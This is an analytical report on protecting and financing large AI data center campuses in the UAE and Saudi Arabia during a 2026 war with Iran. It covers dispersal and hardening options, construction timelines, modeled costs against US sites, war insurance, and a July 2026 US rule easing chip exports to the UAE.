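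A training run can be split across sites in the UAE if the builders pay for enough fiber. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers. That same year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, a method in which sites train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges of updates. This greatly reduces the fiber needed, though the original tests used models thousands of times smaller than a trillion-weight model.

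A training run split across several sites would recover from an attack more easily than one on a single campus. Each surviving site would have a full copy of the model's weights, so engineers could restart on fewer chips, though training would be slower. But damage to the fiber connecting the sites could interrupt the run even if every data center was intact. The extra copies would also give a thief more places to steal the weights from, so dispersing the campus to reduce its physical exposure could increase the risk of theft that critics have warned about.

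If OpenAI uses the campus mostly for inference, as most of the 2025 announcements suggest, dispersal would reduce performance only slightly but would raise construction and staffing costs.

### Underground halls, air defenses and stronger buildings

Building underground would protect servers from most drones and from falling debris. But the operator has to release the chips' heat at the surface, so some cooling equipment would remain exposed, as would some power connections. Amazon's site in Bahrain lost power after a strike nearby, and an underground server hall could fail in the same way.

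Excavation also delays the start of work on the server hall. Technicians have to bring heavy racks through tunnels or shafts whenever they replace a generation of chips, and they need more elaborate ventilation, fire protection and escape routes.

According to Reuters, officials are considering mountain sites only for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Companies in the United States, China and Europe already run data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Most of the UAE is flat desert, with mountains in parts of the north and northeast, so these sites would need new power and fiber connections. They could suit a few important systems, but digging out enough space for several gigawatts of chips would be a much larger project.

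Moving military work into the mountains would also strengthen the legal protection of the main sites, but it might not keep them safe. RUSI points out that cloud companies don't publish customer lists or say where they run each customer's work, so an attacker can't reliably tell which buildings a military uses.

Interceptors are the only reported measure that would destroy a drone before it reached its target. They need trained crews around the clock and a steady supply of ammunition, and RUSI lists depleting air defense stocks among Iran's aims. Jamming equipment uses no ammunition and interferes with the signals many drones use to navigate or receive commands. It is less useful against weapons that don't depend on those signals, and it can disrupt civilian aircraft and communications nearby.

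Soliman describes a choice between giving data centers their own air defenses and relying on national systems. Dedicated defenses make the most sense for one enormous campus. With a dozen smaller sites, the UAE would have to buy and staff a dozen systems or leave some sites with weaker cover. Dispersal and local air defense therefore compete for the same money and people. An air defense battery is also itself a military objective, so placing one beside a civilian data center could draw more attacks to the area.

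Blast-resistant concrete would help most against near misses, fragments and the spread of fire. It would help less against a direct hit by a large missile and would not protect equipment outside the walls. Builders can include it in a new design fairly easily, but thickening the walls of a finished building is slow and may require stronger foundations.

Backup power and cooling address the failures that caused much of the damage at Amazon. A site with spare chillers can lose a few and keep running if the spares are far enough away to survive the same strike. Generators can replace grid power, but not during a fire like the one at the first Amazon building, where firefighters cut all the power. Spare equipment also needs maintenance and regular tests, and a project this large would have to buy more of the turbines, generators and transformers that data center builders everywhere are already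 waiting for.

Fattah and colleagues cite the only published cost estimate for any of these measures. Integrated Security Systems estimates that features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers could add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. For Stargate UAE, which Reuters puts at $30 billion, that would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or much less if the percentage applies to the cost without chips. The estimate does not appear to include tunnels, interceptors or duplicate power plants. The company also sells blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making protection look affordable.

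### Construction by December 2026

Work on the campus continued through the war. State-backed companies added measures to protect workers at the peak of the fighting, according to people who spoke to Fattah and colleagues.

Land clearing for the first two buildings began in June 2025, and satellite images from that November showed both partly built, according to Epoch AI. The expected opening then slipped a little. Informa Connect cites a December 2025 report in The National that put the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026. By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, and in September Khazna promised the fourth quarter. The war may have caused the delay, but delays of a few months are common in projects of this size.

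On December 8, Khazna announced that it had finished construction of the two buildings. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* says the site is now entering commissioning, and that mobilization for the next phase is "getting underway". During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and network, first separately and then together under a heavy load, so the 200 megawatts of computing are not yet in service. The announcement is the main evidence that the buildings are finished, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is more than a year old.

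A photo caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) describes the first phase of the campus as complete. That is true only if the first phase means 200 megawatts. The US Commerce Department used the term in May 2025 for a full gigawatt. The 200 megawatts are a fifth of that and 4 percent of the campus's full 5 gigawatts.

Supporters of Gulf siting expected construction to survive a crisis, and the completion of the two buildings is evidence for their view. Contractors kept working on a project that Iran had threatened by name, in a country it had hit repeatedly. But both buildings were well advanced before the war, so abandoning them would have wasted most of the money already spent. Finishing them was an easier decision than starting a new building under the same threat would be.

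The announcement of two finished buildings at the original site neither confirms nor contradicts the reported dispersal, because Reuters' sources had said that the first phase would continue there. The published summary does not give the next phase's location or mention any protection against air attack.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the full gigawatt will be running in January 2028. That looks optimistic after the December announcement. The first two buildings took about 18 months from land clearing to completion. If work on the next ones is only now beginning and goes equally fast, they will be finished in the middle of 2028, not counting commissioning. Epoch AI also assumes that the UAE will add eight more buildings like the first two. If the UAE puts them underground or on new sites, the construction time of the first two will be a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

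## Saudi Arabia's Humain projects during the war

Saudi Arabia and the UAE made their AI agreements with the United States in the same week, and Iran attacked both countries during the war. But no public report shows that Iran hit a data center in Saudi Arabia, and Humain, the state-backed company that buys American chips for the kingdom, kept announcing projects through the autumn of 2026. If lasting differences protected the Saudi sites, the critics' warning about physical exposure applies to some parts of the Gulf much more than others. But Iran may simply have chosen other targets, in which case it could still attack Saudi data centers later.

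### What Humain has running and what it has planned

American AI chips were running in Saudi Arabia before the war. Semafor reported in 2025 that Humain and the American chip company Groq hosted what they called the world's largest AI inferencing hub, with users in more than 130 countries. The hub is in Dammam, on the Gulf coast. Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that Humain was also building data centers there and in Riyadh, and planned to open them with up to 100 megawatts each in the second quarter of 2026.

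The number of chips delivered since then is not public, and no total has been confirmed in chips or megawatts. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reported only that Humain had received "at least some" Blackwell chips in December 2025, and that some government services were reportedly using them. On August 31, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Chips from at least three American companies are therefore in use.

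Saudi Arabia's data center capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Saudi data cited by Hancock (2026) in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*. These figures cover all data centers in the country, not just Humain's or those with AI chips.

Most of Humain's program is still to come. In the table below, the AMD venture's targets come from Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) and the Nvidia expansion from EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The last three rows come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* and *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (all 2026).

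| Project | Planned size | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 250 megawatts more from 2027, 1 gigawatt in total by 2030 | First chips running in August 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | First chips due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Data center with xAI | More than 500 megawatts | Announced in November 2025 |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast | 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts | Under construction, due in 2028 |
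| Al-Saad, in Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Out to tender in October 2026 |
| Very large campus | 6 gigawatts | Infrastructure contractor chosen by September 2026 |

The sizes can't be added together because some rows describe chips and others describe buildings that may hold those same chips. Humain also has an agreement with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts of chips starting in 2026, according to Fortune (2025).

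The Nvidia expansion is the most specific of these plans, but its 27,000 chips are less than 5 percent of the 600,000 that Humain spoke of a year earlier. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain did not name. Humain had promised xAI an 18,000-chip cluster of about that size, so xAI could be the customer, but the match may be a coincidence.

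### What Iran attacked in the kingdom

Iran fired at Saudi Arabia from the start of the war, mostly at American forces and oil facilities. Missiles damaged American refueling planes and a radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base, southeast of Riyadh, and attacks on the base wounded 29 American troops in one week. Two drones started a small fire at the US embassy in Riyadh. The Ras Tanura refinery, near Dammam, shut down after debris from intercepted drones set part of it on fire, and reopened on March 13. A drone also came down at a refinery in Yanbu, on the Red Sea coast, more than 1,000 kilometers from Iran.

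This record does not include any data centers. When Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, discussed the war in September, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026) described attacks on AI infrastructure "in other parts of the Gulf".

According to CSIS, none of the 29 sites on Iran's first list of technology targets, published in March, was in Saudi Arabia. eKantipur's *Iran targets major tech companies in West Asia* (2026), a machine-translated news report, includes Saudi Arabia among the target locations, but this is probably an error, since All Israel News agrees with CSIS. Iran did threaten Saudi industry later in March, when Iranian media published a separate list of industrial targets that included the Saudi steelmaker Hadeed, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

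Iran's later threats were broader. The IRGC's list of 18 companies included several with offices or data centers in Saudi Arabia, as bne IntelliNews reported in *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened cables, data centers and AI facilities across the region if the war escalated sharply again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). He repeated the threat to data centers on CNN in late November, and did not exempt Saudi Arabia either time. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as promising the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if the White House ordered new strikes.

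### Why Iran may have spared Saudi data centers

Distance protects some Saudi sites but not all. Dammam is roughly 250 kilometers from the Iranian coast, about the same as Abu Dhabi. Riyadh is about 600 kilometers away and Oxagon about 1,200. A Shahed drone flies at around 185 kilometers per hour, so it would take less than an hour and a half to reach Dammam, more than three hours to reach Riyadh and more than six to reach Oxagon. The extra time gives defenders more chances to find and shoot down the drone. Some of Iran's shorter-range missiles can't reach Riyadh. But Iran's allies in Iraq are closer to much of the kingdom than Iran is, and the Houthis in Yemen can threaten the Red Sea coast.

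Iran damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain in March and April and claimed another strike there in July, but no report describes an attack on the Groq hub or Humain's building site in Dammam. Distance can't fully explain the difference, because Amazon's Bahrain sites are within about 60 kilometers of Dammam, and weapons that reached them could have reached Dammam too.

Saudi Arabia's size is an even weaker explanation for the lighter damage so far. The kingdom is about 25 times as large as the UAE, but data centers are fixed targets, and Iran easily found Saudi refineries and air bases. Size matters more for future construction, because Humain can put sites more than 1,000 kilometers apart, which the UAE can't do within its borders. Humain would then have to defend or harden each site.

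There is also no good evidence that Saudi air defenses performed better. Saudi Arabia reported interceptions a few at a time, so its record can't be fairly compared with the Emirati interception rate of about 94 percent in the first 11 days. The kingdom had help from a Greek Patriot crew, which shot down two ballistic missiles aimed at refineries, and from Pakistan, which sent fighter jets and 13,000 troops after the April ceasefire. But Iranian weapons still hit an air base, an embassy and a major refinery, all of which the defenders had strong reason to protect.

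In the CSIS article, Farsakh favors a political explanation, that Iran attacked the UAE more heavily because of its closer ties to Israel and Washington. He cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged war could shrink the Saudi economy by about 3 percent and the Emirati economy by about 5 percent, but those of Kuwait and Qatar, which had also kept their distance, by as much as 14 percent each. These forecasts don't settle the matter, because losses also depend on how much oil and gas a country can still export, which makes them a poor measure of how heavily Iran attacked it.

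Comparing the two national AI companies gives his argument some support. Responsible Statecraft reports that Humain, like G42, had to phase out Huawei equipment to get American chips, yet the coverage of the IRGC's list singles out G42 and not Humain. bne IntelliNews attributes this to Iran's view that the UAE was sharing intelligence with the United States and Israel. If that is right, Iran cared more about the UAE's wider politics than about whose chips a company bought.

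But Saudi Arabia was not neutral. It hosted American forces, and press reports in May revealed that it had secretly attacked launch sites inside Iran. That disclosure may end any protection it gained from its cautious public position.

A simpler reason is that Amazon had not yet opened its Saudi cloud region. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that at the end of August Amazon was still preparing to launch the region in 2026. Amazon is the only American cloud company known to have lost data centers to Iranian attacks, so its absence in March removed the most likely target. Google and Oracle had cloud regions in the kingdom, but the confirmed damage from Iranian attacks elsewhere in the Gulf was mainly to Amazon's facilities.

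Iran's choice of targets therefore explains the Saudi record better than geography or air defense does. Politics and Amazon's absence both probably influenced that choice, but the evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. Amazon's absence is temporary. Once its Saudi region opens and Humain's larger clusters are running, Saudi Arabia will have more of the kind of facilities Iran attacked in Bahrain and the UAE.

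### How Humain responded to the war

Amin told Martin in September that Humain was "hardening" the defenses around its data centers and had spread the centers across the country. He said Saudi Arabia was applying the lessons Aramco, a Humain shareholder, had learned in securing its oil facilities. Aramco's experience should help with barriers, air defense and repairs, but less with keeping customers supplied after a hit, because computing, unlike oil, can't be stockpiled.

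Humain's plans only partly match this description. Dammam, Riyadh and Oxagon are far apart, but the company has also chosen a contractor for a single 6-gigawatt campus, larger than the one the UAE was reportedly planning to split up that same month. The campus alone would have about as much capacity as Humain hopes to have in total by 2034. The contractor is joining early enough to help with the design, so Humain could still divide the site or protect it better.

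Humain's construction at Oxagon may not be a response to the war, although Oxagon would be the obvious place to move computing away from Iran. MEED reports that Neom, the Saudi development that includes Oxagon, agreed on the site with the developer DataVolt in February 2025, a year before the war. The agreement called for 1,500 megawatts by 2028, but the builders now expect 100 megawatts that year. The war may have contributed to the delay, but Saudi Arabia was also cutting spending on many large projects.

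Humain still aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, and told Bloomberg in early September that it was on track despite the war, according to Hancock. That is difficult to check, because a company can keep a 2030 target while its early sites fall behind. Humain's announcements that autumn were mostly about new capacity rather than the Riyadh and Dammam buildings due that spring.

Humain's main American suppliers have stayed. AMD and Cisco expanded their venture in August, and Nvidia followed in October. Amin said that demand had not slowed and that Humain's computing was about 30 percent cheaper than elsewhere. He added that large technology companies had committed in advance to buy capacity, and that Humain was borrowing against those commitments. Humain also has a $3 billion partnership with the American investment firm Blackstone to finance data centers.

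These claims deserve some caution because Humain is looking for investors. It plans to list its shares by 2029 and, according to Bloomberg, wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centers. Just Security reported signs of weakening demand for advanced chips in the region and noted that Humain executives gave few details of their plans on a Saudi podcast in May. Still, the order for an American customer in October is better evidence of demand than Amin's assurances.

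Local opposition to data centers in the United States gives American companies a reason to keep looking abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area.

### Chip supply outside the July 2026 rule

Humain still needs American licenses to buy its chips, while the July 2026 rule lets G42 buy chips without a license. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other state in the Middle East has the UAE's status. Humain's 2030 target would take about 665,000 chips at 35,000 per 100 megawatts, which is 19 times what its November 2025 license allows. Most of the program therefore still needs approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

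The new order of 27,000 Nvidia chips might fit under the existing license, which covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. But Humain plans to install Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, and each of those chips could count as more than one GB300. AMD's chips also need licenses, so either they count toward the same 35,000 or BIS has issued approvals that it has not publicized.

Amin told Martin that he saw no "obstacles or issues" in obtaining chips. He said an AI partnership the two governments signed in November 2025 gives Humain access to all it needs. The exact terms are not public, and a political promise can take a long time to become a license. In 2025, Humain waited six months for its first license.

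It is not publicly known whether Saudi Arabia has asked for the same treatment as the UAE. Just Security predicted in July that it would "no doubt" do so. Soliman told Hancock in September that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". But Humain has another good reason to seek outside money, because the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely on it less. Kurt Davis Jr., an adviser at the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that the planned share listing was about "funding discipline" and monetization.

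According to Semafor, the Commerce Department justified the UAE's new status partly by the country's support for the American war against Iran. Saudi Arabia was more guarded in public, which may therefore have both helped keep its data centers off Iran's first target list and left Humain behind G42 in access to chips. The slower route has an advantage for critics who worry about China, because BIS can attach new security conditions each time Humain needs a license.

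## The cost of building in the UAE during the war compared with the United States

*The Compute Coalition*, a June paper from the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), estimated that before the war a data center in the UAE would have been worth 3.5 percent more to its owner than the same one in the United States. With a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, it would be worth 1.7 percent less. Even the prewar estimate is much more modest than the claim by the chief executive of Humain, a Saudi company, that its computing is about 30 percent cheaper than elsewhere, which outsiders can't easily check.

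In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote the best-known case against placing AI computing in the Gulf, but their policy views don't seem to have shaped the prewar estimate, which ranks the UAE first of ten countries. Just Security repeated the wartime result in its July article on the new chip rule.

### How the model works

The model covers 12 years of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center. A large cloud company builds it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, pays from its own profits rather than borrowing, and replaces the chips every four years. The costs of construction, electricity, staff and taxes vary by country, but revenue is the same in each. An hour on a GB200 initially sells for $10, the chips are in use 70 percent of the time, and the price falls as newer chips arrive. At full capacity, the site initially brings in nearly $200 million a month.

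The paper converts these cash flows into a single sum, the life cycle value. It discounts them by about 6 percent a year after inflation, because money earned later is worth less. It also adds a value for the business at the end of the 12 years, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The American site's life cycle value is about $10 billion.

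In this model, delay matters more than any other cost tested. A one-year delay costs the American site $543 million, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Cheap land and labor make little difference, because roughly 70 percent of the capital cost is computing equipment, which sells for similar prices worldwide.

Discounting $10 billion for one more year at 6 percent reduces it by $566 million, so the model's cost of delay is essentially the cost of receiving the money later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also write that a late data center could leave an AI company with weaker models and fewer customers. The $543 million does not appear to include these losses, so it probably understates the harm to a company like OpenAI.

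The estimated time from approval to first operation was 22 months in the UAE before the war and 24 in the United States. Each figure averages two estimates, one for using gas turbines at the site until the grid connection is ready and one for waiting for the grid.

This two-month gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The American estimate starts from 20 projects with known start dates, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power. It then raises those averages to 18 and 30 months, because connection queues have grown and the sample may favor fast projects. Without that adjustment, the overall American average is 19 months, which would make the United States faster than the UAE. The Emirati estimate depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a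 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that nobody had yet built a data center of more than 100 megawatts in the UAE.

GovAI's own comparison of a 100-megawatt site found similar total costs in the two countries, with cheaper energy in the United States and cheaper construction in the UAE. It did not model the time needed to connect a large site to the grid, which the Carnegie paper describes as the main Emirati advantage. But by the Carnegie model's American figures, two months is worth only about 1.2 percent of the site's value. The rest of the 3.5 percent must come from something else, probably lower taxes.

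### Which wartime assumption matters most

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a short war and a long one.

| Assumption | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | 0.5% of capital cost | 1% of capital cost |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

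The paper does not report how much each assumption contributes, but the contributions can be roughly estimated. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the reported price of Stargate UAE, a 100-megawatt site costs $3 billion. A 10 percent increase in the $900 million not spent on computing equipment adds $90 million. Insurance at 0.5 percent is $15 million a year, or about $126 million over 12 years after discounting. A six-month delay costs $353 million in the American version of the model. Together, these three costs equal 5.7 percent of the site's value, close to the 5.2-point gap between the prewar and short-war results.

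The six-month delay therefore accounts for most of the UAE's disadvantage. Without it, the UAE would be almost 2 percent ahead. Removing only the insurance or only the higher construction costs would still leave the UAE slightly behind. The two countries would be about level if the delay were three months, or if building in the United States took three months longer.

The opening of Stargate UAE's first stage slipped by about three months, so a similar delay seems realistic for a project that was well advanced when the war began. A project that started during the war could easily lose more time.

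The model assumes equal revenue in both countries, and a difference could also reverse the result. A 5 percent increase in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent. If customers insisted on a 1 percent discount for using a site within Iran's reach, the UAE's short-war deficit would roughly double. An outage would do far more harm, and one as long as Amazon's could cost a new 100-megawatt site up to $1.6 billion in revenue.

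### What war insurance costs

Insuring a $30 billion cluster at the model's rate of 0.5 percent costs $150 million a year. That is affordable, since a gigawatt of new chips would earn as much in two or three days at the model's prices.

Insurers were asking for far more than the model's rate in the spring. Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners have to buy separate war cover. In *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, Hoffman (2026) quotes Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, as saying that a $100 million policy cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by early April. The April price is ten times the model's rate. *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (Business Insurance, 2026) reports a higher estimate from S&P Global Ratings, 6 to 8 percent of the value of Gulf real estate.

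| Rate | Basis | Yearly cost for a $30 billion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | Aon, before the war | $75 million |
| 0.5% | Carnegie model, short war | $150 million |
| 1% | Carnegie model, long war | $300 million |
| 5% | Aon, April 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| 6–8% | S&P estimate for real estate, April 2026 | $1.8–2.4 billion |

The model's rate may be high enough, because it is an average over 12 years. One year at 5 percent and eleven at the prewar rate average about 0.65 percent, and a second year at 5 percent raises the average to just over 1 percent. The short-war rate therefore suits a project that pays wartime prices for less than a year. By December the war was in its tenth month, although truces had interrupted it. If the 12-year average rose above about 1.4 percent, insurance would cost more than the six-month delay.

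But in April an owner could not have insured a large cluster at any of these rates. Peiser said that before the war a developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single property, and that Aon could now probably arrange at most $100 million. That would cover a third of 1 percent of a $30 billion cluster. The owner would have to bear nearly all the risk, so the real cost would be the damage it expected to suffer. An owner who saw a 5 percent chance each year of losing a tenth of the cluster would expect to lose an average of $150 million a year, the same as the model's premium. At a 50 percent chance, the figure would be $1.5 billion.

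American campuses are also hard to insure fully, even without a war. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* says data centers can need $10 billion to $30 billion of cover for construction alone, compared with $5 billion to $10 billion for the largest bridges and tunnels. Patricia Kwan, an S&P analyst, told the construction magazine ENR that the insured part of a campus was "only a third, maybe at best half" of its value. A Gulf owner faces both this problem and the shortage of war cover.

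### What lenders did

Insurance matters most to projects that borrow, because lenders want assurance that the buildings and chips securing their loans will keep some value. Wells (2026), in *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers*, reports S&P's view that gaps in cover could limit how such projects are financed. The Carnegie model avoids this problem by assuming that a cloud company pays in cash. Microsoft could do that, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Oracle, one of the two planned operators of Stargate UAE, has financed its data centers mainly with debt.

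An executive at PFG, a private lender active in the Gulf, told Fortune (2026) in June that some funds had paused lending and others had said they would leave. PFG gained business as a result and signed two new term sheets. But private credit in the Gulf totals only about $5 billion, which is too little to pay for a gigawatt of chips.

Pinsent Masons' *Middle East conflict* describes lenders to Gulf projects worrying again about force majeure, the contract clause that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. A contractor who invokes it may be able to finish late without penalty while the borrower's interest keeps accumulating. The UAE's central bank responded to the war by giving banks easier access to cash. A project backed by the Emirati state could probably still raise money, but a private developer without that backing would have found it much harder.

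### Shipping, materials and staff

Ships kept their insurance throughout the war, but it became much more expensive. *World Finance's The business of insuring conflict* reports that the trade bodies for London's insurers deny that a lack of cover was keeping vessels out of the Strait of Hormuz. Rashad (2026) reports in *Qatar LNG Exports Hit Busiest Month Since Start of Iran War* that war cover for a ship entering the Gulf rose from about 0.25 percent of the vessel's value to as much as 5 percent, and was still that expensive in late November.

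This adds little to the cost of a data center. At the 5 percent rate, the charge on a $100 million container ship would be $5 million for the voyage. That is $500 for each of 10,000 containers, which is very little compared with the cost of a load of switchgear or cooling equipment.

Late or missing deliveries are a more serious problem. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which builders in the UAE receive raw materials. Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas, nearly all of which pass through the Strait of Hormuz, were still at about 40 percent of their prewar level in November. That month a projectile set a vessel on fire about 14 nautical miles off the UAE, according to Insurance Journal's *Vessel on Fire After Being Struck off UAE's Ras Al-Khaimah* (2026). Builders can fly in chips, which are light for their price, but not many large transformers.

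Some wartime shortages raised costs everywhere. EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* reports that disruption at Saudi Arabia's Jubail petrochemical complex tightened the supply of a resin used in circuit boards. Copper foil prices rose about 30 percent, and total input costs for some boards rose by as much as 40 percent. Servers with those boards cost more in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, so the increases barely affect the comparison.

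Staffing is a particular weakness for the UAE because most residents are foreigners who can leave. S&P Global's *Middle East war ratchets up real estate risks for UAE banks* (2026) reports that some left in the first month. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, against nearly 70 percent in the United States and more than half in Saudi Arabia. That estimate doesn't cover the electrical engineers and project managers a construction site needs, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect them to be harder to recruit too, possibly with hazard pay. Higher wages would add little to the total cost, but a shortage of people who can connect a substation could delay the whole site.

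### Delays in the United States

The 24-month American estimate assumes a favorable place such as Texas. Just connecting a data center to the grid can take about three years in California and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive. On-site gas turbines avoid the wait for a grid connection, but GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Emirati builders face the same equipment shortages, though their government can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

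The US government has made the shortage harder to solve. According to AGSI, imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted some foreign grid equipment.

Local opposition to data centers is growing quickly in the United States. An Annenberg poll cited by AGSI found that the share of Americans who opposed data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

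The Carnegie model leaves out most of this opposition because it counts time only after a project has its main permits, and residents usually try to stop a project before then. If a company spends a year failing to win over one county and then builds in another, the model still counts 24 months and omits the lost year. Even with 41 local measures, most of the country remains open to builders, but opposition would need to add only about three months to the typical American project to cancel the UAE's short-war deficit.

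Gulf governments are trying to win the projects that American communities turn away, and their own residents have little ability to object. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* cites an April note in which Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE third and fourth among the most attractive places to develop data centers, behind Virginia and Texas. Cox also warned that the war could reduce investment in the region. G42 has hedged too, with four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*.

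### Other host countries

Companies that want to avoid both Iranian drones and American queues could build in Finland, Canada or India, which come next in the Carnegie ranking. In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth. These results partly support the critics, who had named Canada and Finland among the alternatives in 2025. India has cheap labor but a slow grid. The model leaves out the 20-year tax holiday India has announced for foreign data center operators, which could lift it above the United States.

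Germany and South Korea look much worse, at 42 and 40 months. But the authors found that renting chips in South Korea cost 23 percent more than in most of the other countries. If that premium lasted, it would more than make up for the delay. The rental prices were for an older generation of chips, though, and new construction could bring prices down.

Mayank Maheshwari, a Morgan Stanley analyst, told Tom's Hardware that cloud companies could divert projects from the Middle East to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia. Semafor reported that investors expected Europe to benefit as businesses spread their data over more locations. Some alternatives to the Gulf also have dangerous neighbors. Finland borders Russia, and South Korea is well within range of North Korean missiles. Canada and Australia are much harder for a hostile state to reach, but neither can offer the speed that made the UAE attractive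 before the war.

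## The July 2026 rule easing chip exports to the UAE

On July 10, 2026, the same week the June ceasefire with Iran collapsed, the US government made it much easier for the UAE to get American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the country into an export category made up of NATO members and other allies. It also let the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. This was Washington's main decision about placing AI computing in the Gulf after the strikes on Amazon, and it encouraged building more there.

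### How BIS changed the UAE's status

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups that help determine whether an export needs a license. Until July the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which BIS uses to restrict exports that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons or missiles. The 2023 chip controls applied to every D:4 country that was not also in a more favorable group. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register on July 14, removed the UAE from both groups and added it to the favorable group A:5.

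By itself, this move would have ended the license requirement for AI chips for nearly every buyer in the UAE. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8. Because the exemption depends on that list, BIS could have exempted G42 while leaving the UAE in its old groups.

A:5 status matters more for other goods. It allows exporters to use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets them ship without an individual license if the goods qualify and the buyer and seller meet certain conditions. STA now covers some military equipment, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil and gas, desalination and nuclear power in the UAE, though again only for listed recipients. The UAE's removal from D:4 also ended several restrictions on American support for Emirati drone and missile programs.

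Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate controls on sensitive goods. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Emirati officials approached the White House after the war began and pointed to India as a precedent. But India had joined three of the four regimes before the United States moved it to A:5 in 2018.

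| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | STA for other goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but BIS promises a favorable review | No | – |
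| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No | – |

BIS expected the changes to save exporters about 50 license applications a year, which it valued at 25 hours of work and $950. That estimate includes about half an hour to fill in each application but not the wait for an answer, which lasted six months for G42's first license. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that easier access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

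### Three shipments under the rule

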